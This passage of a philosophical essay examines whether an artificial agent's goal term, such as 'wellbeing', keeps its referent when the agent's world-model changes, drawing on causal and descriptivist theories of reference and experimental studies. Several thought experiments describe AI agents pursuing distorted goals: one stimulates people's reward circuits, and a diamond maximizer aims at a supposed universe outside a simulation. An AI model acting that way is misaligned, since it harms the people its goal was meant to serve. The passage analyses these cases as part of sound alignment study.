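# Causal theories of reference and the target of value terms when an agent's ontology changes

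## The question and the argument for preservation

Causal theories of reference hold that a word stands for whatever its history of use leads back to, even if the people who use it have mostly false beliefs about that thing. Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke worked out the central idea for proper names around 1970, and Kripke and Hilary Putnam applied it to words for natural kinds, such as "water". If it also holds for words such as "good" or "wellbeing", an agent with goals expressed in those words could replace its whole picture of the world and still have the same target.

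The designers of an artificial agent tell it to promote human wellbeing. Its model of the world represents each person as having a stream of feelings, some pleasant and some not. The agent treats wellbeing as having pleasant feelings, so it ranks actions by how much pleasant feeling each would produce. Then it adopts a new science of the brain, with categories for how neural circuits respond to rewards, how the brain regulates the body, and what leads a person to call an experience good. "Feeling" is not one of the new science's basic categories, and no single process in it occurs in all and only the cases that the agent used to class as pleasant. The instruction is still "promote human wellbeing", but what is the agent's goal now about?

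The agent's value term may now refer to nothing, because the thing the agent was counting is missing from its new ontology. It may refer to whichever process comes closest to the old idea of a pleasant feeling. Or it may refer to what it always did, and the agent has merely learned that this thing is not quite what it supposed. People are in a similar position. In everyday thinking, we attach an amount of pain to a person almost as a label, as Wei Dai observed in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), but in physics there are only particles with positions and velocities.

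The phrase "ontological crisis" goes back to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where it refers to the point when an agent has replaced its model of the world and its original goal may be ill defined in the new one. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining the problem, though de Blanc thanked Roko Mijic for discussing the ideas with him in 2009.

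### The basic terms

Reference is the relation between a term and its referent, which is the thing, kind or property that the term stands for. The referent of the name "Barack Obama", for example, is a particular man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer. This matters for artificial agents because an agent's goal may be specified by a variable in a program rather than a word of English.

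Descriptive content is the set of beliefs or descriptions that a speaker or agent associates with a term. It can vary from person to person while the referent stays the same. One speaker may think of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband.

An agent's ontology, as the term is used here, is the kinds of things and properties it uses to model the world. This follows computer science, where, as Pärnpuu explains, "ontology" means the way a system represents reality, rather than philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. For example, Wei Dai describes a robot whose job is to find spare change around a house. Its ontology consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours, plus people and pets with a rudimentary psychology.

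An ontology change replaces or revises those kinds and properties. The robot undergoes one when a prankster rewrites its model in terms of particle physics. De Blanc's example is an agent that moves from classical atoms to quantum theory. These changes vary in severity. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the clear human case. Wei Dai doubts that this is much of a crisis, because the believer's ontology still contains the self, other people and inanimate matter after the gods are removed. The wellbeing case is more severe because the agent loses the category in which it stated its goal.

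A value term is a term that people use to evaluate, such as "good", "right" or "wellbeing". A goal term is the word or internal representation that specifies an agent's goal. Some terms are both, as "wellbeing" is for the agent in the wellbeing case, but others are not. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Its article *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The machine's goal term is "diamond", or whatever part of its code counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and "diamond" is not a value term.

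### Two theories of reference

According to descriptivism, a term refers to whatever best satisfies its descriptive content. In Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell's classical version, a term refers only if the speaker has in mind a description that exactly one thing fits.

According to the causal-historical theory, a term refers to what its history of use leads back to. The history begins with a grounding, an event that ties the term to a thing through causal contact with it. Philosophers often call the first grounding a baptism. Later speakers take over the reference from the people they learned the term from, and they don't need to know anything that singles the referent out. In Kripke's example, someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask who Feynman is, and the question will be about Feynman.

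To find what the agent's word "wellbeing" refers to, a descriptivist has to search the new science for something that fits "pleasant feelings" well enough. If nothing comes close, then on this view the word refers to nothing, and the agent's goal has no object. A causal theorist looks instead to the people from whom the agent got the word and to whatever their use of it was causally connected to. The new science may teach the agent a great deal about that thing, but it does not change which thing the word refers to.

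The same contrast appears in the philosophy of science. If descriptions fix reference, the terms of a discarded theory may well have referred to nothing, and the terms of today's theories will presumably turn out to refer to nothing too. In *Further issues*, Devitt explains how such considerations led Thomas Kuhn and others to the view that each theory describes its own reality. Devitt suggests that a different theory of reference could block this conclusion, perhaps one that explains reference by causal relations to the world.

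A dispute in the philosophy of mind is an even closer parallel to the question about goals. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, because the commonsense psychology that posits them is badly wrong. *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (Cohnitz, 2007) reconstructs this argument as depending on the descriptivist premise that the terms of a seriously mistaken theory refer to nothing. William Lycan rejected that premise. He was willing to give up large parts of the commonsense theory of belief and still talk about belief, because he thought the word "points dimly toward a natural kind" that a mature psychology would reveal, though the kind might have only a few of the features that common sense gives it. The same reply can be given to anyone who thinks that an agent's goal of promoting wellbeing is lost when its old ontology is abandoned.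 The agent's word "wellbeing" could have referred to wellbeing all along, even though the agent was wrong about what wellbeing is.

So changing the theory of reference can reverse the verdict. Stephen Stich, who had argued for eliminativism, tried to find out which theory is right by asking people. He asked whether Democritus was referring to the same things as modern science, given what each says about atoms, and whether Mendel was referring to what geneticists now call genes. Cohnitz reports that Stich dropped the project after about a hundred responses because he found little agreement. An informal pilot of that size refutes neither theory, but it makes it risky to assume that the causal answer is what everybody already thinks about terms in mistaken theories.

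### The preservation argument

The case for saying that the agent's goal survives needs six premises. Together they make up the preservation argument.

- P1. If causal history fixes a term's reference, then revising the term's descriptive content leaves its referent unchanged.
- P2. An ontology change revises descriptive content and leaves the relevant history intact.
- P3. That history leads to exactly one thing.
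- P4. Causal history fixes the reference of value terms in this way.
- P5. An artificial agent's goal term belongs to such a history.
- P6. An agent whose goal term keeps its referent goes on pursuing that referent.
- Conclusion. The agent's goal survives the ontology change.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The agent's goal term, "wellbeing", belongs to the history of the human value term (P5), and that history fixes what the term refers to (P4). The history leads to exactly one thing, W (P3), so the agent's term refers to W before the change. Adopting the new science revises what the agent associates with "wellbeing" but does not alter the history (P2). Such a revision does not change the referent (P1), so the term still refers to W. The agent continues to pursue W (P6), and because it pursues the same thing as before, it has kept its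 goal.

This argument depends on how two expressions are read. "Fixes" in P1 and P4 has to mean that history alone determines what the term refers to. If history only narrows down the candidates and a description picks among them, a new description could pick a different one. "The goal survives" has to mean that the target stays the same. Someone who individuates goals more finely, so that aiming at W under the idea "pleasant feelings" and aiming at W under some neural description count as different goals, will not accept the last step.

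Given those readings, anyone who thinks the goal does not survive must reject at least one premise. A descriptivist can grant P1, which is only a conditional, and deny P4. So can someone who thinks "good" expresses approval and names nothing. Someone who accepts the causal theory for value terms may still doubt P2, because an agent with a new science starts applying its old word to new samples, which adds to the word's history. One might doubt P3 because people may have tied "wellbeing" to health, pleasure and prosperity alike, or to nothing real. P5 is doubtful if the string "wellbeing" in a program has no more connection with human usage than a file name has. P6 is a claim about how the agent works, and the agent's software may not work that way.

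Rejecting a premise defeats the argument without showing that the conclusion is false. Suppose descriptivism is true and the new science happens to contain one process that fits the old idea of pleasant feeling almost perfectly. The agent's term then keeps its referent through its description, so the goal may survive even though P4 is false.

Stich and Michael Bishop raised an objection to arguments of this general type that bears on P6. They complained that philosophers who reason from a theory of reference to a claim about what exists leave out a step. Inferring that beliefs exist from the fact that the word "belief" refers to something requires a further premise, that beliefs exist if and only if "belief" refers to something, and Stich and Bishop saw no easy way to establish it. Cohnitz answers that the relevant theories of reference already imply every premise of this form. His answer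 does not help the preservation argument, because its conclusion is about what an agent pursues, and no theory of reference implies anything about that. The argument therefore needs a separate premise to connect reference to what the agent pursues, and that premise is P6.

### Referent, belief and behaviour

P6 is easy to overlook because people tend to confuse three questions: what the term refers to, what the agent believes about the referent, and what the agent does. Writers on artificial agents mostly ask the third. Pärnpuu, for instance, describes the problem as connecting goals to models so that a change in the model does not change the goal's effect in the world. The causal theory addresses the first question, and the answer to one question can change while the answers to the others stay the same.

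Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn from physicists that heat is disordered kinetic energy. "Heat" still refers to what it always did, and everyone's beliefs about heat have improved. Yet one person may go on valuing warm summers, while another decides that a universe of moving particles contains no real warmth and stops caring. The article recommends the first response as a principle about how one should respond, without claiming that agents do respond that way. Both responses are internally consistent, so a wish for coherence would not decide between them. P6, read as a prediction, therefore does not follow from the fact that the referent stays the same.

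The gap can be wider with machines. The spare-change robot crashes after its upgrade because the part of its program that scores outcomes needs a list of household objects and gets particles instead, so the robot stops pursuing coins even though its model of the world has become more accurate. The diamond machine fails more strangely in one version on Arbital, where it can consider only universes made of classical atoms with no inner structure. After it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. The machine then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

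This thought experiment concerns an agent with unlimited computing power, so it is not evidence of how actual systems behave. It does show that it can be hard to tell which premise has failed. The programmers' word "diamond" referred to diamond throughout. If the machine's goal term inherited that referent, P6 is false of the machine, because it has stopped pursuing the diamond around it. But one could equally say that its goal term never referred to ordinary diamond, only to a structure of indivisible carbon atoms that our universe does not contain. In that case, P5 is false of the machine.

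The agent can also have a false belief about what its term refers to, even if the rest of the argument holds. Suppose the term "wellbeing" keeps its referent and the agent continues to pursue that referent, but the agent mistakenly concludes from its new science that wellbeing is strong activity in a certain reward circuit. It will then try to stimulate that circuit in as many people as it can reach. Its goal has survived in the sense the argument concludes, but those people may be no better off.

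## Reference fixed by causal history

P1 needs to be tested against Kripke's and Putnam's accounts, even though it sounds true by definition that if causal history fixes what a term refers to, new beliefs about the referent cannot change which thing that is. Both accounts give descriptions some role in reference, and an ontology change could affect that role. The test is therefore to find where beliefs about the referent still matter in each account.

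### Kripke on names

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, gives a rough picture, rather than a finished theory, of how names refer. In this picture, a name's reference starts with a grounding, as when parents name a baby. Kripke also allowed groundings by description, as with Neptune. If the astronomer Le Verrier named the planet before anyone had seen it, he must have used the name for whatever was disturbing the orbits of certain other planets.

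The name then passes from the parents to their friends and eventually to people who have never met its bearer. A speaker at the far end of this chain may have forgotten whom he got the name from, or be mistaken about it, but the actual chain still determines the referent.

Each link also requires the person learning the name to intend to use it for whoever their source uses it for (Holton 2005, lecture notes on Kripke). In Kripke's example, someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they start a new chain. The intention is a state of the speaker's mind, but it doesn't require any belief about what the referent is like.

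The best-known argument for this picture is Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke supposes that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and got the credit. A descriptivist has to say that when these people use the name "Gödel", they are talking about Schmidt, because he is the one person who fits their description. Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel.

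*Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) splits descriptivism into two theses. The first, which Kripke can accept, is that competent speakers associate a description with every name. The second is that a thing is the name's referent if and only if it satisfies that description uniquely or best. The Gödel case counts against both directions of the second thesis, because Schmidt satisfies the description without being the referent and Gödel is the referent without satisfying it. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) gives the real example of Giuseppe Peano. Most people who have heard of him know him only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind invented them first. It would be odd to conclude that all these people have been talking about Dedekind.

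Another of Kripke's cases is closer to an ontology change. Suppose no prophet was ever swallowed by a big fish or did the other things the Bible says Jonah did. There may still have been a real man behind the legend, in which case Jonah existed and the stories about him are false. Unlike in the Schmidt case, nobody fits the description. The wellbeing agent could be in the same position once nothing in its new science fits "pleasant feelings".

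For names, P1 looks safe. Learning that Gödel was a thief would not change the naming of a baby in Brünn in 1906 or the causal chain from that naming to present uses of the name. Grounding a name by description doesn't threaten P1 either, because the description is used only once, when the reference is fixed. *Reference Borrowing* (Devitt and Porter 2025) distinguishes between fixing a term's reference and borrowing it. Even if a description fixed the reference of "Neptune", people who pick up the name later only borrow its reference and needn't know the description, let alone believe it.

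The exception is a change in the speaker's intention. Suppose the wellbeing agent decides that from now on it will use "wellbeing" for activity in a certain reward circuit, whatever its teachers meant by the word. It has then stopped borrowing. P1 is true only if "revising descriptive content" excludes changes of this sort. (Gareth Evans argued that a name can move to a new bearer even while every speaker intends to follow the one before.)

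### Putnam on kinds

A name has one bearer, but "water" covers every puddle and ocean, including those nobody has seen. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, explained how contact with a few samples can determine what else the word applies to. When somebody points to a glass and says "This is water", the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that stuff is what people around there mostly call water. Science has to find out what makes two samples the same liquid. It turned out to be chemical composition, so "water" already referred to H2O in 1750, when nobody knew this.

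Putnam (1973) had already described Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and rain consist of a different liquid, XYZ, which is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. People there call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, then correct themselves after analysing the liquid. In 1750, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet one would have been referring to H2O and the other to XYZ.

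In the Twin Earth case, speakers share the same descriptions but refer to different things. P1 requires the reverse, different descriptions with the same referent, and Putnam's account also yields this result. Chemists in 1950 and speakers in 1750 had very different beliefs about water, but both groups used the word for whatever is the same liquid as the samples.

"Electron" is harder because nobody can point to one. In 1897 J. J. Thomson bent cathode rays with electric and magnetic fields and concluded that they were streams of particles much lighter than atoms. Niels Bohr later described electrons as circling the nucleus on definite orbits. Quantum mechanics eliminated the orbits, and in quantum field theory an electron is an excitation of a field. If "small body that circles the nucleus on a definite path" fixed the reference of Bohr's word, the word referred to nothing. On the causal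 account, Thomson, Bohr and today's physicists all refer to whatever produced the effects in Thomson's tube. The grounding does need a description, "whatever causes this", but that description mentions only an effect, and later physicists still accepted that the effect occurs.

Putnam also held that speakers can rely on one another. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. This can't fully explain how reference stays the same, since in 1750 no expert could have told H2O from XYZ. At that date, the samples and the same-liquid relation must have fixed what "water" referred to.

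This account still relies on descriptions. Devitt and Porter note that Putnam's pointing comes with a description, and they quote his later remark that "descriptions play a key role" because those who introduce a term must be able to identify what they are talking about. The word "liquid" is part of such a description. Without something like it, pointing at a glass would not settle which of the many kinds in the glass the speaker means.

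P1 is weakest where it relies on the same-liquid relation. Putnam said that two samples stand in this relation if they share important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. If people's interests in 1750 settled which properties count, a later change of theory cannot alter the referent. But if each generation applies its own standard of importance, a new ontology could bring a new standard, and the word could come to cover different things even though the original samples are the same. This risk is small for water, because chemical composition explains so much of the liquid's behavior that it would be important for almost any scientific purpose, but it is larger where several underlying properties compete. So P1 holds for kind terms only if the grounding settles the sameness relation as well as the samples.

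### An example with numbers

Later descriptivists such as John Searle relaxed Frege and Russell's demand for a perfect fit and let a name refer to whatever satisfies most of a cluster of descriptions, some of which may matter more than others. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a theory handles a change of belief.

Suppose speakers associate five descriptions with a term, weighted 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. On the cluster theory, the term refers to a thing only if the descriptions true of that thing have a total weight above 0.50. Speakers originally tied the term to a thing X and believed all five descriptions of it, but a new theory shows that the first two are false of X. The other three have a total weight of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, so the term refers to nothing on the cluster theory. On the causal theory, it still refers to X.

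| What the new theory implies | Score of X | Referent on the cluster theory | Referent on the causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first description is false of X | 0.70 | X | X |
| The first two are false of X | 0.45 | nothing | X |
| The last three are false of X | 0.55 | X | X |
| The first two are false of X but true of Y | 0.45 (Y has 0.55) | Y | X |

The third row shows that the number of mistakes matters less than their weight. A descriptivist could get the right referent in the second row by lowering the threshold to 0.40, or by letting the term refer to whatever scores best. Neither change helps in the fourth row, because Y scores higher than X whatever the threshold. That row has the same structure as the Gödel case, with Y in the role of Schmidt.

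On the causal theory, the entries in the last column would be the same even if all five descriptions were false. That seems right for the name "Gödel", but it can seem to allow reference too easily for theoretical terms in science. This is one reason some philosophers combine history and description in hybrid theories of such terms.

### Causal descriptivism

Descriptivists can answer Kripke by choosing their descriptions more carefully. Holton's first attempts include "the person called 'Aristotle'" and "the person who is widely believed to have taught Alexander". The equivalent for Gödel would be "the man people credit with the proof", which fits Gödel and not Schmidt. Kripke replied that such descriptions risk being circular. If every speaker uses "Gödel" for the man the others credit under that name, nobody has fixed whom the name refers to.

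A better reply turns the causal theory into a description. David Lewis and Frederick Kroon developed this view, causal descriptivism, in the 1980s. They held that speakers associate a name with something like "whatever is responsible, in the right way, for our use of this name". Gödel, not Schmidt, fits that description. The reply is hard to defeat with examples, because anyone who judges that "Gödel" refers to the thief must have some grasp of which causal histories matter, and the causal descriptivist can say that this grasp is the description.

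Causal descriptivists concede that the beliefs people would ordinarily mention, such as that Gödel proved a theorem or that water is clear, do not fix reference. They also agree with Kripke that a term refers to whatever its causal history leads to, but disagree about why the history determines the referent. Kripke holds that a suitable history is enough by itself, while causal descriptivists hold that it counts because speakers defer to it.

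Critics object that the phrase "in the right way" relies on the causal theory without stating it. Teachers and textbooks are also responsible for our use of "Gödel", so the description has to exclude them. The only known way to do this is to specify which causal relation matters, and it is then unclear why speakers also need to have that relation in mind. Children use names correctly without any apparent view about what is responsible for their use of them.

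Either way, a causal descriptivist can accept most of the preservation argument. The wellbeing agent can replace everything it believes about feelings and circuits without changing what "wellbeing" refers to, as long as it still takes the word to stand for whatever is responsible for the word's use. Only revising that belief could change the referent. This is the same exception as before, except that it involves a belief instead of the intention to follow one's source.

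Some modern descriptivists concede less. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* applies to medical terms a theory that gives a word such as "water" two layers of meaning. In the first layer, a description of surface features, roughly "the drinkable liquid found in rivers", picks out whatever actually fits it. In the second, the word stands for what the description picked out, H2O, even when people talk about imaginary situations. This explains how somebody can know that rivers contain water without knowing that they contain H2O. On this theory, an ordinary description still fixes the reference. Someone who gave up that description could therefore lose the word's connection to H2O, and P1 would not protect them from this.

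### What people judge about such cases

Kripke's argument relies on a judgment that philosophers assumed nearly everyone shares. Machery and colleagues were the first to test that assumption. They predicted that Westerners would favour the causal answer more often than East Asians, because earlier psychological studies had suggested that East Asians classify things more by similarity and Westerners more by causes.

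Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004) gave four short stories in English to students at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong, and analysed the answers of 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. Two stories were based on Kripke's Gödel case and two on his Jonah case. In the first Gödel story, John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, and the students had to say whether John's "Gödel" referred to the person who really discovered the proof or the person who took the credit for it. The causal theory predicts the second answer. Western students gave the causal answer to an average of 1.13 of the two Gödel stories (about 57%), and Chinese students to 0.63 (about 32%).

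On the Jonah stories the two groups averaged 1.23 and 1.32, and the difference was not significant. In these stories the descriptivist answer is that the speaker is not talking about any real person. Machery and colleagues suggest that both groups may have found this answer uncharitable, or that the stories may have been too long and complex. If charity is the explanation, the high scores are weak evidence about reference, even though the Jonah stories resemble an ontology change more closely than the study's other design does.

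Van Dongen and colleagues pooled 13 studies of this kind, including the original, with 4,691 participants. For Gödel stories in the original format, Westerners gave causal answers 55% of the time and East Asians 36%. Across all story types, the figures were 58% and 50%. The average difference is real, but the studies vary so much that a new one with Western participants could plausibly find anything from 35% to 77%. At least one replication failed to reproduce the cultural difference. Causal answers rose to 66% for Westerners and 39% for East Asians when researchers asked whom the participants themselves would take John to be talking about, though this result comes from only six tests.

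Kripke was too confident in writing "we", since even among Westerners a large minority gives the other answer, but these numbers don't show that the causal judgment is rare. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *What is in a name* that the cultural difference already exists in children.

Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, objected to asking people for opinions about reference and instead tested how people use names. In one task, American participants read that students in Hong Kong know Tsu Ch'ung Chih only for determining the times of the solstices, but that he had stolen the discovery from another astronomer. When asked whether "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" was true, 81% said it was. Devitt and Porot concluded that their results as a whole count "decisively" against classical description theories of names.

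Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, doubt that any of these stories measure what they are supposed to. The narrator says that the famous man stole the discovery, so participants may just be repeating what they have read. To check, Toorman and Haukioja rewrote the stories with words for tools and games, whose reference presumably depends on function or rules. In one version, students have heard only that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. The main experiment recruited 1,193 British participants, of whom 150 failed an attention check. In ten of the twelve rewritten stories, a clear majority still gave the supposedly causal answer.

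Toorman and Haukioja also tested whether the causal theory is true of words for tools. They asked 103 further participants whether the old word applied to a new device with the same function but different materials or workings. For four of the five words, between 78% and 98% said it did. For "magnometer" the figure was 60%, which chance could explain. People mostly classified by function or rules, as one would expect if the causal theory is false of such words.

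This is a serious problem for the whole line of experiments, both as evidence for the causal judgment and as evidence that cultures differ. It is less serious for the original Gödel story than for the others. In the main experiment, 74% gave the causal answer about the name in that story, compared with 49% for the matching tool word and 31% for the game word. Answers to the original question may therefore reflect something specific to names, though the raw percentages probably overstate it.

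The evidence on kinds only partly fits Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, metal or animal that lacked the underlying nature of water, gold or tigers. In some versions, it still had all the surface features. Participants could say that it belonged to the kind, that it didn't, or that it did in one sense but ultimately not in another.

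For the Twin Earth liquid that looks and tastes like water, 25% of respondents chose Putnam's answer, that it is not water. Another 21% said that it is water, and 54% said that it is water in one sense but not in another. For gold, 68% chose the two-sense answer, and for tigers, 42% did. When the liquid was undrinkable and did not look like water, 81% said that it was not water.

A compromise option may attract people who are unsure. In a second study, Tobia and colleagues therefore asked 182 people to rate their agreement with its two halves separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For things with the right surface features, participants gave an average rating of 4.73 to the claim that there is a sense in which they belong to the kind, and 4.39 to the claim that there is a sense in which they don't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues also cite a 1994 finding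 by Barbara Malt as evidence against chemical composition being the only standard. Her participants thought that tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, yet people count salt water, not tea, as water.

Experts may judge differently from laypeople. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* found partial support among chemists for the idea that being H2O is what makes something water. This fits Putnam's division of labour rather well. If laypeople defer to chemists about what counts as water, their mixed answers do not settle what their word refers to. But how far they defer is an open question, and they might still hold that the Twin Earth liquid is water in one sense, even if chemists told them otherwise.

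Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon use experimental work in *Ambiguous Reference* to argue that a kind term can have a causal-historical reading in one conversation and a descriptivist reading in another. If they are right, P1 is true of a kind term on the first reading but does not apply to the second. The question of whether the term's referent survives a change of theory would then have no answer until the context determines which reading applies.

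Mallon, Machery and colleagues go further in *Against Arguments from Reference*, arguing that intuitions about reference differ so much between cultures and individuals that philosophers should stop drawing substantial conclusions from theories of reference. The preservation argument draws such a conclusion. The case against such arguments assumes that people's answers in experiments reveal how their words refer, which Toorman and Haukioja give reason to doubt. But anyone who shares this doubt cannot cite those answers in favour of Kripke either.

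Tests of usage avoid part of this difficulty. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) had people produce sentences with a biological kind term and found that both descriptive and causal elements helped determine its reference. They suggest giving up the assumption that one theory fits every kind term, since some terms are probably causal-historical, some descriptive, and others ambiguous or hybrid. On that view, evidence about "water" or "Gödel" cannot show that the causal theory is true of "wellbeing", so P4 needs separate evidence.

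## Thick and thin causal chains

According to P2, an ontology change leaves a term's history intact. This is trivially true of the past, but the history continues after the change. The wellbeing agent keeps applying "wellbeing" to people it observes, now using its new categories, and each application may be a new grounding. If later groundings help determine what a term refers to, P2 could be true at the time of the change but become false later.

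A few new groundings should matter less to a term that already has thousands than to a term that has one. It is natural to say that some causal chains are thicker than others, but philosophers of reference have no settled definition of thickness. As a working definition, a term's causal chain is thicker the more groundings the term has, the more varied and recent they are, and the more information about the referent they carry. (Strictly, a term with many groundings has a network of chains behind it.)

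### The parts of thickness

Devitt (2025) explains in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* that most names have many groundings. People name a thing once, but they ground the name again each time an encounter with the thing prompts them to use it. In Devitt's view, one grounding is enough for reference, and more groundings in the same thing do not change how the name refers. The number of groundings starts to matter when people ground the name in something else.

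Variety matters because many groundings can depend on the same mistake. Suppose two babies get swapped soon after their mothers have named them, and everyone calls the wrong one "Jack" for the rest of his life. His friends and teachers ground the name in him thousands of times, but these groundings aren't independent checks on each other, since they all go back to one mix-up. A relative who could recognise the baby first named Jack in some other way might have exposed the mix-up.

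*The causal theory of names* (Evans, 1973), the source of the swapped babies example, also contains a story that shows why recency might matter. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a hermit arrives, some older villagers wrongly take him for Turnip, and the nickname spreads. The older villagers would withdraw the name from the hermit if they learned the truth. Once they have died, everyone left may know "Turnip" only as the hermit's name, in which case it refers to him. But if the old stories about the youth matter enough to the younger villagers, the name could still refer to the youth.

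So the thickness of a causal chain depends on the information people have from a thing as well as the number of times they have met it. The two main theories, Evans's and Devitt's, measure thickness differently. Reading a book about water adds to the information a reader has from water, which matters on Evans's theory. On Devitt's theory, the reader has only borrowed the word's reference from the writer, which adds no new grounding.

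The causal chain behind "Goliath" is thin, because nobody alive has met him and everything people say about him comes from a few old texts. Even the one thing most people believe about him, that David killed him, may be false, since another passage in the Bible says Elhanan did. "Water" has a thick chain, since people drink water, wash in it and analyse it every day. The thin chain behind "Goliath" isn't fragile, because people are unlikely to mistake a stranger for him. A term with a thin chain is at risk of changing its reference when people who know it only from hearsay come across something that seems to fit it.

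### Madagascar

This is roughly what happened to "Madagascar", the best-known case of a reference switch. Evans took the example from Isaac Taylor's 1898 book on place names. According to Taylor, Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors, and a name for part of the African mainland passed to the island off the coast.

Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did. Every link therefore meets Kripke's condition for passing on a name, yet the chain leads back to the mainland. If the simple causal theory were true, anyone who now says that Madagascar is an island would be saying something false about part of mainland Africa.

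The actual history is more complicated. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the island around 1500, and his crew called it Saint Lawrence. Their maps probably already showed a large island labelled "Madagascar", and people only later applied that name to Dias's island. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century rather than the seventeenth, though the philosophical argument doesn't depend on the date.

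Local people had presumably grounded the name in the mainland many times, but Europeans had only Polo's hearsay. When Europeans began to use the name for the island, they had no earlier groundings of their own to compete with the new ones. A term can therefore have a thick causal chain in one community and a thin one in another, and its reference shifts in the community with the thin chain.

Evans rejected the causal theory as it stood but did not return to descriptivism. He agreed with descriptivists that the information speakers associate with a name helps determine its referent, but denied that the referent is whatever fits that information. A person sees an object only if it causes their visual impression, however well it matches that impression. Similarly, a name refers to "the source of causal origin of the body of information" that a speaker associates with it.

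Such a body of information usually has several sources, and Evans held that the name refers to the dominant one. Suppose an impostor took the place of an unknown army officer called Napoleon, then rose to power and fame. Nearly everything we have heard about "Napoleon" comes from the impostor, so we should say that Napoleon once impersonated an unknown officer. If the impostor took over only late in the career, the name still refers to the original man, and we should say that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo. Likewise, most of what people today associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so on Evans's view the name refers to the island.

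According to Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, Evans explains what makes one source dominant entirely by how speakers would react if they learned the facts. But a descriptivist can use the same reactions to decide which of a speaker's descriptions count most. The two theories would then always pick the same referent, and Evans's would be hard to tell apart from causal descriptivism.

If Noonan is right, the preservation argument has a further problem, because a new ontology can change how an agent would react. The wellbeing agent might have said before the change that a miserable person with an active reward circuit was not well, but say afterwards that he was. Its dominant source could then change without any new grounding. Evans could avoid this by measuring dominance differently, perhaps by the amount of information from each source. But López García (2025) observes in *A step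 toward dynamic externalism* that Evans's account has no procedure for determining which source is dominant.

### How multiple groundings allow a switch

Devitt explains the Madagascar case by letting later groundings help determine reference. He starts from Kripke's example of two people who see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and talk about what Jones is doing. In one sense they are talking about Smith, because seeing him caused their remarks, but "Jones" is still Jones's name. Devitt holds that an occasional grounding in the wrong thing, like this one, does not affect what the name refers to. If such groundings form a pattern, the name's reference becomes indeterminate for a while and then switches.

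This also suggests why "Madagascar" changed reference and, in Kripke's story about Schmidt, "Gödel" did not. According to Noonan, Burgess explains the difference by acquaintance: later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through others, while the user of "Gödel" is not acquainted with Schmidt. In Devitt's terms, nobody was grounding "Gödel" in Schmidt. Noonan objects that acquaintance can't be essential, because Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description, and a new practice could start that way by accident. That is possible, but on Devitt's theory paradigm names get their reference through perceptual contact, so false beliefs alone do not change what they refer to.

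A term can thus keep its reference under a new ontology if people go on applying it to the same things. When chemists learned that water is H2O, they still used "water" for the liquid in rivers and glasses, so their new groundings reinforced the old ones. P2 is doubtful when new categories lead people to apply the term to something else.

One could protect P2 by denying that later speakers have any such influence. *Reference and Causal Chains* (Bianchi 2020) criticises Devitt for allowing it. On Kripke's picture, as Bianchi understands it, ordinary speakers take over words that already have referents and play no part in determining what those referents are. But Kripke suggested in a 1974 discussion that the intention to use "Madagascar" for the island, which began as an error, could become so habitual in the community that it overrode the intention to follow earlier speakers. He called this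 answer vague and tentative, but it still lets later use change the referent, so adopting Kripke's view does not save P2.

### Michaelson's defence of the causal theory

Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tries to account for the Madagascar case without weighing groundings against each other. He proposes that people can baptise something unintentionally. It is hard to distinguish an unintentional baptism from an ordinary mistake, such as calling Smith "Jones", and Michaelson says the difference lies in what happens afterwards.

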